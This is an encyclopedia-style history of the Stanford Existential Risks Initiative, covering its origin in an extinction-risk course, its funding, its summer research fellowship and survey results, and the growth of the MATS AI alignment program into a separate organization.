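# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and its summer research fellowship

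## From a course on human extinction to a Stanford initiative, 2017–2020

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). It teaches students about threats to the survival of civilization and pays some of them to research those threats for a summer. Two faculty members, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, started it with a group of students in May 2020. In 2021 SERI also began a research program on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. That program, MATS, later became a separate organization.

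An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization would not recover. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for any risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if societies rebuilt afterwards. SERI has tended to treat the two terms as synonyms. Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, a call for applications for 2025, uses both for risks that could cause civilization to collapse, without mentioning recovery. Its four main examples are nuclear war, pandemics, hostile or uncontrolled uses of AI, and climate change and other environmental damage so severe that a thriving civilization could not survive it. These examples come more or less unchanged from the course that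 SERI grew out of.

### The course

In the summer of 2017, Luby emailed Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had just accepted a job at Stanford and was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He told The Stanford Daily that he said yes at once (*Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats*, 2020). Another Stanford Daily article, *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), reports that he agreed within half an hour.

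Luby is an epidemiologist and professor of medicine who has worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, home to an air command base that he considered especially exposed to Soviet missiles, and this led him to think about human extinction. Edwards had worked on climate change for thirty years and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. At Stanford he directed the program in Science, Technology and Society (STS). Their research covered disease, climate and nuclear weapons, so AI was the one threat outside their main fields.

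They first taught THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", in spring 2019. In its second year it had about 100 students. The course counts toward Thinking Matters, a requirement for first-year students. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student organizer who later ran SERI's programs, told the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he believed the course had drawn the highest enrolment of all the Thinking Matters options for two years. Since first-years had to take one of these courses, the enrolment is better evidence that they preferred this one to the alternatives than that they would have sought out the subject unprompted.

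Besides doing the readings and joining discussions, each student researched a potential existential threat for the first assignment and worked out how to mitigate it for the second. Henry Bradley chose a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and Zixian Ma chose a misaligned AI system that causes human extinction. The course also covered the psychological and social barriers that keep societies from recognizing such threats. Another student, Vinjai Vale, told The Stanford Daily that dwelling on the problems alone could be depressing and that the second assignment gave some hope. SERI later made much the same point to donors in a statement included in Founders Pledge's 2021 assessment, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. SERI said that students arrived so aware of the threats that they risked being "paralyzed by hopelessness", but responded with energy once teachers paired the analysis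 with solutions.

The second run of the course coincided with the first months of COVID-19. Luby and Edwards added material on pandemics but did not treat the new disease as an extinction risk. Luby was concerned with extinction or a collapse in which humanity lost all science and art and was "reduced to being largely illiterate", with no hope of recovery. The class also looked at the bubonic plague, which emptied whole cities in Europe, and at the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. Edwards drew a lesson about climate from the lockdowns. Drastic changes in individual behavior were cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 percent, which suggested to him that the solution was to change infrastructure rather than rely on voluntary restraint.

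The course also led to a new track within the STS major, Catastrophic Risks and Solutions. The track is broader than the course, and its students can study disasters that don't threaten the human species, such as a large Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide.

### The students and the launch

Luby said that the interest in the first year's course surprised him. The course also attracted attention from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of its members regard preventing extinction as one of the best ways to do this. Luby recalled that someone from the movement, "maybe Kuhan", approached the two professors, and that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, approached him too. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was then president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism. The Stanford Daily amended its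 account of his role two days after publication. According to the amended version, he helped design SERI with others and did not connect Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's money.

The STS program, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community launched SERI together on 15 May 2020. It was based at CISAC, within the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Luby and Edwards led it, and around 20 undergraduates took part, including former THINK 65 students and members of Stanford Effective Altruism. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that SERI's mandate, to promote education and research on existential risk at Stanford, was "pretty open-ended". Two years after the launch he was still the only full-time employee, and students did most of the organizing.

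Jeyapragasan's retrospective, *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), describes how a student group came to have that capacity. When he took over in mid-2019, the group effectively had one organizer, Jake McKinnon, and held a thinly attended weekly discussion and the occasional talk. He credits the turnaround to McKinnon, who spent many hours that year talking with a few curious newcomers, including him. The first year of work then went mostly into finding five to ten committed organizers and starting SERI. Most of the growth came in the second year, the 2020–21 academic year.

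He partly credits a sense that nobody else would do the work and a willingness to act on unusual conclusions. Friendship also mattered a lot. The organizers ate lunch together every day, and some shared a house. The more practical lessons were that students responded far better to career advice than to appeals for donations, and that weekly programs kept people involved while single talks did not.

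His best-documented example is the group's introductory reading program. At first, 15 to 20 students met in one large weekly discussion. Despite free food, only one of them became more involved, largely because of a friendship with an organizer. He then split the participants into groups of two to five, each with its own organizer. After that, five to ten Stanford students regularly asked to do more at the end of the program, and one to three became highly active organizers each quarter. This before-and-after comparison covers only one campus, and the organizers were also growing in number and experience during that period, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the smaller groups.

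The pandemic also helped. In an earlier post on running the group during that time, Jeyapragasan wrote that letting outsiders in took little extra effort once everything had moved online. The group's weekly programming roughly doubled, and more than half the participants in a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, came from outside Stanford.

He thought other universities could repeat the growth, but he lists considerable advantages that a group run by unpaid students in their spare time would lack. A grant paid him to organize, nominally for 20 hours a week, and he worked about 40. He was in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the movement has many members, and he says he was lucky in his colleagues.

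Jeyapragasan gives little detail about mistakes in the retrospective. He calls the group "very suboptimally run", but the only failures he describes are the oversized discussion and the years of one-off talks before it. He was more forthcoming in the 2022 interview, where he said he had tried to turn the group into a "factory of impact", with too much outreach and too many big programs, and had neglected the members who already cared most. He also thought that organizers, himself included, too rarely started with the problem they wanted to solve and then worked out what a student group could usefully do about it.

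His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a criticism then circulating within the movement that groups that measure success by the number of highly engaged members slide into persuading students when they should be informing them. Jeyapragasan had recommended roughly that measure in 2021, and he now agreed with much of the criticism. The criticism is directly relevant to SERI because its student organizers came largely from the same group, and a university program has more reason than a campus club to separate teaching from recruitment.

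### The money

Open Philanthropy's support began before SERI had a name. Its *Stanford University* reports a December 2019 recommendation of $250,000 to the university so that Luby and Edwards could add student research and a speaker series to their teaching. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* dates a second grant, of $1.5 million over two years, to January 2021. Open Philanthropy listed student fellowships, career development and faculty support among that grant's purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* announces a later grant of $630,000 with no specified use.

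Other funders gave far less. According to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given SERI $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $60,000. The five grants total about $2.57 million, and Open Philanthropy supplied some 93 percent of that, so SERI depended almost entirely on one donor for general support.

Open Philanthropy described its first two grants as support for student education and placed the third under the aim of "growing and empowering the community" of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave fuller reasons when it recommended SERI to donors in 2021. It expected SERI to help build an academic field and to create a "talent pipeline" that would lead students into work on existential risk, some of them eventually as leading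 scholars or policymakers. It also thought that Stanford and CISAC would lend SERI credibility, that a modest gift might have an outsized effect because SERI was so young, and that other leading universities might imitate it. Jeyapragasan reported in August 2021 that SERI had already inspired a similar initiative at Cambridge, with another on the way at Harvard and MIT.

Founders Pledge identified two modest funding needs: about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow who would do research and teach, and the same amount toward the salary of Edwards, who had no tenured post at Stanford and relied on grants and gifts. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had used background research by Open Philanthropy and received unrelated grants from it. Its recommendation should therefore not count as a second, independent judgment.

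It also openly stated its main doubt, that any effect of SERI would probably be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested in existential risk may need many years to reach a position of any influence, and by then SERI will be one of several things that shaped their career. Isolating its contribution would require knowing what a participant would have done had the program not accepted them. The retrospective offers only a guess about this, and for the student group rather than SERI: perhaps half of the group's most committed members would not have become so committed without it.

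### The first summer

SERI's students began by designing a summer research program. Jeyapragasan later explained the motive by comparing their situation to software engineering, which has standard textbooks for job interviews and internships even for first-year students. Someone worried about human extinction had no such path, and a summer of paid research would at least let them try the work with a mentor and alongside others.

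The program ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. SERI offered undergraduates stipends of $7,500 each. Open Philanthropy's money was to cover 10 to 20 projects, so the stipends would total $75,000 to $150,000, well within the grant of the previous December. Jeyapragasan spoke of scores of detailed applications on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, above all, climate change. The Stanford Daily added that accepting them all would have taken millions of dollars, which looks imprecise, since $2 million would pay for more than 260 stipends. Students who missed out could still do part-time projects or attend the speaker series.

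The newspaper's two reports differ on how applicants got mentors. According to the May report, applicants had to find a mentor themselves and write a project proposal. According to the June report, they proposed risks to investigate and SERI matched them with mentors experienced in the field. Both could be partly right if SERI found mentors for promising applicants who had none, but neither report mentions this.

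In a guide for later applicants, SERI asked for proposals of up to 500 words that gave a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce existential or global catastrophic risk, and the applicant's main doubts. Projects related to climate change or pandemics had to bear on the worst cases. A study of the worst outcomes that climate models imply for solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet, was within scope, but a study of climate change and health in California was not. SERI also warned applicants against questions too large for ten weeks, such as which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics or how humanity should govern all of AI.

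## The fellowship opens to applicants worldwide, 2021–2022

Only Stanford students could apply for the first summer fellowship. In spring 2021 SERI opened the fellowship to applicants worldwide. The ten-week program stayed online, as it had been during the first pandemic summer.

The wider intake filled a gap left when Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects, announced in *Summer Research Fellowship* that its own program would not open in 2021. In that six-week fellowship, a beginner wrote a research article with help from a more experienced researcher. Applicants ranged from people who had not yet started university to people with doctorates. SERI told prospective applicants that junior researchers had few comparable opportunities that summer and that FHI staff had offered to help run SERI's program. Founders Pledge described it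 as an internship that SERI co-hosted with FHI researchers.

Applicants in 2021 still had to submit a research proposal. SERI advised them to read earlier work on their topic first and to explain who would use their findings and how the findings would reach them. One of its good examples proposed design specifications for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to prevent anyone from using the DNA to build a pandemic pathogen. An example of a poor method was the single sentence "I will use my studies of economics to answer my research question."

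Money for the larger program came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handled finances and logistics for SERI programs. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for the fellows' stipends, and it later recommended another $400,000 for BERI's work with SERI on the fellowship. Stipends were $7,500 in both 2020 and 2022. At that rate, the first grant would cover 28 stipends and the second 53. The $610,000 was in addition to Open Philanthropy's general support for SERI.

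### Berkeley and remote, 2022

*Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) advertised the next program as ten weeks in person in Berkeley, California. The program covered technical and governance research on AI safety, along with biosecurity, nuclear risk, climate change and projects to build up the research field. SERI could not help with visas, so international applicants could join only remotely.

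About 325 people applied and SERI accepted 33, of whom 12 worked in person and 21 remotely. (Another count, which may reflect earlier plans, gives 11 in person and 17 remote.) SERI planned a week in late July when everyone would meet. It covered travel and accommodation for those who came in person.

SERI had also dropped the research proposal, so applicants no longer needed a research question to get in, as they had in 2020 and 2021. They wrote short answers to a few questions, which a program coordinator and the manager for the relevant risk area assessed. The manager then interviewed promising applicants and found mentors for those SERI accepted, sometimes based on the projects they preferred. The new process was open to able students who did not have a research question yet, but managers and mentors had to do more of the work of finding a good one.

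Nearly every SERI fellow who answered a survey that summer credited themselves with less than half of their project idea, while most fellows at a similar program in Cambridge credited themselves with more than half. The Cambridge program had asked for a long essay and chose mentors to suit the project each fellow wanted to pursue.

### What the fellows worked on

Founders Pledge mentions two early projects, a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, known as AI "takeoff". SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine more by title, without authors. Their topics include a bird flu that spreads between people, the safety of engineered communities of microbes, and public opinion in India as a factor in nuclear risk.

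Two of the nine projects are about AI governance. "China's National-Team Approach to AI Policy Making" presumably deals with the technology companies the Chinese government has chosen to lead particular areas of AI. The other is "Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races." A treaty is self-enforcing if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes one such bargain, in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Nothing connects that paper to the SERI project, and neither SERI project has a readily traceable paper or author.

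The list omits the best-documented AI governance project. In the summer of 2021, Nicholas Emery-Xu, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), modelled how information affects the danger of a race for advanced technology. The work became a journal article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. In their model, states compete to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, and safety efforts slow a state down in the race.

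The question was whether rivals are safer when they know how capable the others are. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had used a simpler model to show that, if the rivalry is fierce enough, the risk of disaster rises as competitors learn more about each other. In their model, each competitor has a capability *x* and gives up an amount *s* for safety, which leaves a performance of *x* − *s*. The best performer always wins, and its technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

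In a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace that result to two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the slightest lead guarantees victory. They replace it with a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. Armstrong's model is the case where *m* is infinite. When *m* is very high, rivals who discover that they are almost level cut safety drastically, because any small edge will win. At more moderate values, cutting safety brings less advantage, and most states that know their relative position spend more on safety, while those that don't keep taking risks. Openness about capabilities is therefore often the safer policy, except in highly decisive races.

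The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. The draft instead makes overall safety a weighted sum, γ × (the winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (the loser's safety). For plausible weights, the risk grows as overall safety depends more on the loser, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's caution. The model takes as given how decisive the race is, so a government deciding whether to reveal its AI capabilities would still need to know that about the real race.

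Emery-Xu later became affiliated with FutureTech, a research group at MIT, and held a fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2024 he published articles on the international governance of AI and on the economics of AI-assisted research. SERI deserves some credit for the race paper, since the 2022 draft acknowledges its financial and logistical support. It deserves little credit for bringing Emery-Xu into the field, because he had already been a summer fellow at FHI in 2020 and a research assistant to Robert Trager, one of his co-authors, on a related project about technology races.

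One of the nine featured projects, Bergerson's *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), was a technical review of how an AI system could infer what several people want by watching them interact. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from behavior to the goals, or "reward function", that would explain it. Early methods assumed that people choose optimally, although people often don't.

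Bergerson illustrates this with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. These two preferences are inconsistent under standard expected utility theory, so a system that assumed people were perfectly rational would draw the wrong conclusions about what such a person values.

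The usual remedy is to assume that more valuable courses of action are more likely, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so that mistakes are possible but serious ones are rare. Bergerson found that researchers mainly used extensions of this method, called maximum entropy, to handle error in groups. But the calculations suited only small problems, and random error could not account for systematic biases. Bergerson also found the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, a poor model of human behavior and recommended more flexible alternatives. The review compared existing work and included no new experiments. A Sage Andrus Bergerson, presumably the same person, helped organize SERI's side of the 2022 fellows' survey.

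Another featured title matches *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, an article that Pham, García Martínez and colleagues published in January 2022. They asked whether people could eat adequately if a nuclear war, volcanic eruption or asteroid strike blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. They found that diets combining low-cost foods that existing technology could still produce met most nutritional needs, with some potentially chronic deficiencies. The work came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and SERI does not identify which of the six authors was its fellow.

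There appears to be no full public record of the fellows from these years or of what they did next. Those who can be traced are mostly people who published or kept a public CV, so fellows who left research, or went into government or industry, are probably underrepresented.

### The joint survey of 2022

The closest thing to systematic evidence is a survey that SERI ran in 2022 with its counterparts in Cambridge (CERI) and Switzerland (CHERI). All three ran paid, mentored summer programs and together reported 78 fellows.

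| | SERI | Cambridge | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 325 | about 650 | about 80 |
| Fellows | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Acceptance rate | about 10% | about 4% | about 26% |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Pay | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) |
| Setting | mostly remote | shared housing and office | at least a week and a weekend together |

The Cambridge fellows lived at Emmanuel College. Their program ended with a research symposium, and *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* collects the talks.

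Fellows received questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Sixty-eight answered at least one, but only 20 answered all three. To stay anonymous, each fellow made up a code and had to enter it again on each questionnaire. Fifty people completed the last questionnaire, but the survey's author could link only 25 of them to their first answers. Any before-and-after comparison of individuals therefore covers less than a third of the fellows. Those who were disappointed or had lost interest may well have been less likely to complete the questionnaires.

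The first questionnaire asked what fellows would have done if the program had rejected them. Across the three programs, the most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism, independent research or study, nothing related to their career, and a job in effective altruism on another problem. Some had hoped to get a grant for independent work. If these answers are accurate, many fellows would otherwise have spent the summer on something else or worked without a mentor. This is decent evidence that the programs changed how people spent ten weeks, but little evidence about their later careers.

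Working in person seems to have helped fellows make contacts. By the end, fully remote fellows felt able to ask about 4 other participants for a career favor, such as an introduction, compared with about 10 for fellows who had spent some or all of the summer together. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with about 2 others, compared with about 5 for the rest. Partly in-person fellows did about as well as fully in-person ones, which suggests that a week together may provide much of the benefit. These figures pool all three programs, but only SERI had a substantial number of fully remote fellows, so the comparison also reflects differences between SERI and the other two. SERI's remote group also included international applicants who had no other option.

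Fellows rated their enjoyment of the programs 8 or 9 out of 10, with Cambridge about a point above the others. The survey's author had been involved with the Cambridge program since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, though not run it day to day. Comparisons that favor Cambridge therefore call for some caution, although living and working together would also explain its higher score. The author did report bad news about Cambridge, where one fellow claimed to have lost 200 hours to organizational problems.

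Only a few results describe SERI separately. Women made up about 14 percent of its respondents, the lowest share of the three programs. SERI and Cambridge fellows were more likely than Swiss fellows to give their mentors top marks for usefulness and friendliness.

#### Research skills

Fellows rated how much the program had improved their research skills, on a scale where 5 meant as much as an academic internship of similar length. The pooled average was 5.7, a modest endorsement, though some fellows may never have done such an internship to compare the program with.

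At the beginning and end, fellows also rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of at least a year. The average barely changed, moving even less than the previous measure. Many ratings rose slightly, and a few fell sharply. At all three programs, comfort with starting an organization or running a large event, which the programs did not teach, rose more than comfort with research.

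One reader of the results found this puzzling, since fellows had also listed learning to do research among the most valuable parts of the summer, and wondered whether most had been comfortable with research from the start. The survey's author also found the results confusing and suggested two other explanations. Fellows might have improved while also discovering how hard research is, which would make comfort a poor measure of skill. Or they might not have improved much but preferred to think that they had. Self-ratings can't show which explanation is right, and the two agreed that the obvious next step was to ask the mentors.

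#### Commitment and selection

The programs were meant to lead people into careers in reducing existential risk. Fellows estimated the chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to such work. The pooled average was already about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. SERI and Cambridge fellows gave similar estimates. Swiss fellows started with lower estimates and changed them more. Four lowered theirs considerably, and another reported the largest increase of any fellow.

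The programs may have had an effect even though the average stayed flat. An estimate that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2, and a small rise would be hard to detect with only 25 linked answers. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the margin of error on the average would be about 0.08 in either direction. There was also no comparison group of similar applicants whom the programs had turned away, so it is unclear whether fellows' commitment would have faded or stayed the same without the summer. Fellows answered the first questionnaire after they were accepted, so any encouragement from getting in would not show up as a change.

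Selection made a large change even less likely. A program that takes one applicant in ten, or one in 25, can fill its places with people who have already read about existential risk and planned a career around it. An applicant who puts the chance of such a career at 0.9 can raise that estimate by at most 0.1, while one who starts at 0.3 can raise it by as much as 0.7. If the program admits only people like the first, it will barely move the average, however good the summer is. It may still make committed people better at the work or help them find jobs, but this question would not measure that.

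The Swiss program accepted a much larger share of its applicants, but its founder, Naomi Nederlof, pointed out that this was only part of the explanation. The program had deliberately chosen some people who knew little about existential risk, many of whom had heard of the program through Swiss university newsletters. Nederlof considered them riskier choices, but thought the program might affect them more because they were less likely to find a similar opportunity elsewhere.

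An organizer at the University of Chicago reported more encouraging results with newcomers. The student group there runs a 12-week in-person fellowship on AI and biosecurity, according to UChicago EA's *The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR)*. In 2022 it advertised only to the university's own students, and about two-thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Among those who had not known about existential risk before, the organizer saw a "dramatic increase" in familiarity with the work and in how important they considered it. Many also wrote that they now intended to work on it. Chicago used its own questionnaire, and the organizer gave no figures. Fellows would also be expected to know more after twelve weeks of study, and those who intended to work on existential risk may not have gone on to do so. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that programs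 with the most committed applicants could change their minds the least.

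## MATS: from a six-week SERI trial to a separate organization

In 2021, newcomers to AI safety could take AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course from the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, but there was no obvious next step after it. People who finished the course knew the main arguments but often lacked a mentor, colleagues to discuss research with, or an income while they tried doing research. SERI's summer fellowship offered a mentor and a stipend, but it covered all existential risks. That autumn, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, two SERI organizers who had already worked on its hackathons and summer research programs, started a program for AI alignment alone.

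The trial was called ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS. "Theory" meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher from outside Stanford, was the only mentor.

Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop (2021) described the trial in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. The organizers asked mentors on the Cambridge course to suggest promising participants, then interviewed them. Those they chose got six paid weeks at ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each signed up for one existing piece of research from Hubinger's selection, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Each participant then wrote a post to explain that research clearly and extend it. The organizers expected 10 to 15 of these new posts and published them in December 2021.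 Hubinger judged each one and decided who would go on to two months of original research, alone or in a team, on a problem from his own list.

This was an easy way to find out who could understand a difficult argument and add to it, but the selection depended entirely on one person's judgment. The organizers did invite other researchers to offer mentoring to anyone whose post impressed them.

### The 2022 cohorts

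The second cohort, in summer 2022, had six mentors. One was Stuart Armstrong; a SERI summer fellow had reworked his model of technology races the year before. Anyone could now apply, and each mentor set their own selection questions. Participants spent four weeks on reading and online discussion, then did a two-week research sprint with a mentor. If that went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. MATS offered $6,000 for the first six weeks and $16,000 for the rest, and covered housing and other expenses. The $22,000 total was nearly three times the summer fellowship's stipend. Unlike the fellowship, MATS could bring in international participants, on business visitor visas.

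The organizers wanted to support many approaches to alignment because nobody yet knew which would work, and they wanted to avoid having them all fail for the same reason. They believed that many capable people lacked only contacts, colleagues, money or the nerve to take a risk. Mentors' time was the scarce resource, so the organizers would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

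One reader of the announcement pointed out that a student who might lose the Berkeley place after a two-week sprint would be giving up other summer plans for an uncertain one, so the format could put off the cautious people MATS hoped to reach. The reader suggested several shorter sprints with different mentors. MATS later reduced the risk differently, by advancing participants to the research phase by default. In summer 2023, 60 of 69 advanced, and most of the other nine had worked under two mentors who had told them their chances beforehand.

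Leadership changed during 2022. Ryan Kidd, who was finishing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and had done independent alignment research for SERI, became co-executive director. Christian Smith, who had studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, later became chief operating officer. MATS now describes both as co-founders, although Zhang and Warlop had run the trial.

*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced a third cohort for that winter, with 17 mentors. It began with six weeks of online training, followed by two months in Berkeley with seminars or workshops two or three times a week. Mentors would meet participants for an hour or two each week and choose the initial research direction, but participants were supposed to develop their own as they went along. Some could then continue for another two months, in Berkeley or London.

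### Whose money and whose staff

SERI paid for none of this. The winter announcement told applicants that SERI "cannot provide any funding" and that the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, would cover the stipends. Most of the documented money came from Open Philanthropy, which sent it to three other organizations.

The first organization involved was BERI, which already handled Open Philanthropy's money for the summer fellowship, so an arrangement was in place when the MATS trial needed funds that autumn. AI Safety Support, another nonprofit, joined for the third cohort and was paying the stipends by late 2023. The third organization was Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London, which Open Philanthropy paid for office space and operations when participants moved from Berkeley to London.

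| Cohort | BERI | AI Safety Support | Conjecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, from late 2021 | $195,000 | – | – | $195,000 |
| Second, summer 2022 | $1,008,127 | – | $457,380 | $1,465,507 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | $245,000 | $3,830,268 |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | – | $1,669,782 |
| All four | $3,679,337 | $2,778,840 | $702,380 | $7,160,557 |

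Open Philanthropy did not name a cohort for the first London grant, but made it in October 2022, just after the second cohort finished in Berkeley. The four cohorts together received about three times as much money as SERI did in general grants from Open Philanthropy, and none of the cohorts' money went through Stanford.

MATS was short of money in summer 2023, after its third cohort, and had to limit the number of participants per mentor. By the following winter, the stipend for the whole program had fallen from $22,000 to $12,000.

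BERI also employed the staff. In June 2023 MATS advertised for a community manager, up to three coaches for participants and four people to run operations, and BERI was to employ or contract all of them. One job description listed SERI among the "relevant organizations" that the new employee would deal with, next to BERI, Conjecture and several Berkeley office providers, so by then MATS was treating SERI as an outside partner. Calling MATS a "SERI program" therefore meant that SERI's organizers had started it and that it carried SERI's name.

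### Leaving SERI

MATS was still using the SERI name when it recruited staff that June. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, which opened applications on 20 October 2023, called the program "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The organizers did not explain the change there or in their review of the summer program. They most likely dropped "SERI" because the program's staff, offices and money by then all came from outside SERI.

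The legal separation took longer. Open Philanthropy's next grants, apparently in November 2023, went to BERI for its work with AI Safety Support on MATS, with no mention of SERI. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was making grants directly to MATS Research, which is now a separate charity. The initials MATS stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars by late 2023 and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security.

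SERI can take credit for starting MATS. Its organizers saw the gap, persuaded Hubinger to mentor and could receive grants within months. The Stanford name probably also helped a six-week trial look respectable to applicants and funders, although Open Philanthropy already knew the organizers and might have backed them anyway. It is harder to credit SERI with what followed, because the first participants came through the Cambridge course, not from Stanford, and nearly all the mentors worked elsewhere. The mentors' affiliation matters more, since the organizers considered mentors' time the main limit on the program. In a survey of the last cohort to start under the SERI name, 61 percent of participants attributed at least half the value of MATS to their mentor (Drew, Gil and colleagues, *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*).

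Losing the Stanford connection did not noticeably hurt recruitment. That last SERI cohort drew 461 applicants, and the summer 2026 cohort drew about 2,200. Interest in AI safety grew a lot over those years, so the Stanford name might still have attracted more applicants, but MATS clearly no longer needed it.

### Size and selection in 2026

MATS now runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. About three-quarters of participants, now called fellows, stay on for a funded extension of six to 12 months. *Applying to MATS* (2026) reports that more than 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021, along with more than 100 mentors from organizations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an announcement from a few weeks earlier, gave the number of researchers as 446, perhaps because it left out the cohort about to start.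 Kidd said MATS usually takes 100 fellows twice a year, and that it planned to raise this to 120 and add a third program in autumn 2026.

In summer 2023 MATS accepted 15 percent of applicants. For summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or between 5 and 6 percent, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's own data. The 2026 cohort was the first to go through one central review. Previously each mentor's group had assessed its own applicants.

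A language model screened the first applications and then scored those that passed. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35 percent from technical ability and 15 percent from soft skills. The research portion counted in full only if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the groups they wanted to join. The top 600 or so applicants could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

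Selection on this scale is still partly guesswork. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A commercial coding test was a worse predictor. Applicants who were admitted had usually scored higher on it than those who weren't, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because mentors rate only admitted applicants, and if most of them did reasonably well on the test, the remaining differences may be too small to matter. The analysis still recommends giving the test less weight, which is sensible given that the result was the same in all three cohorts.

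The research has also moved far from the trial's first-principles theory. A third of the projects in summer 2023 tested AI models or demonstrated what they could do, and a fifth studied how models compute their answers. The tracks for 2026 were experimental research, theory, computing infrastructure, technical governance, and policy and strategy. Technical governance covers questions such as how to check that an AI company is following a rule. MATS has also offered a track in compute governance, which deals with controls on the hardware that runs AI systems.

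### What alumni went on to do

*Applying to MATS* reports that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have co-founded an organization or research team in the field. Kidd has given the same figures for alumni from before 2025. Neither source explains how MATS calculated the figures or how it treated alumni it could not trace.

The 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covered people who had finished the program before winter 2023–24, including those from the SERI years. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research, and 78 percent of those gave MATS at least part of the credit. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had met a research collaborator at MATS.

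MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the selection study, warns that people with good outcomes were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound. Only ten of the 60 participants in the summer 2023 cohort responded. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Its commentary says that skills came up less often than connections and credentials, which the counts do not support.

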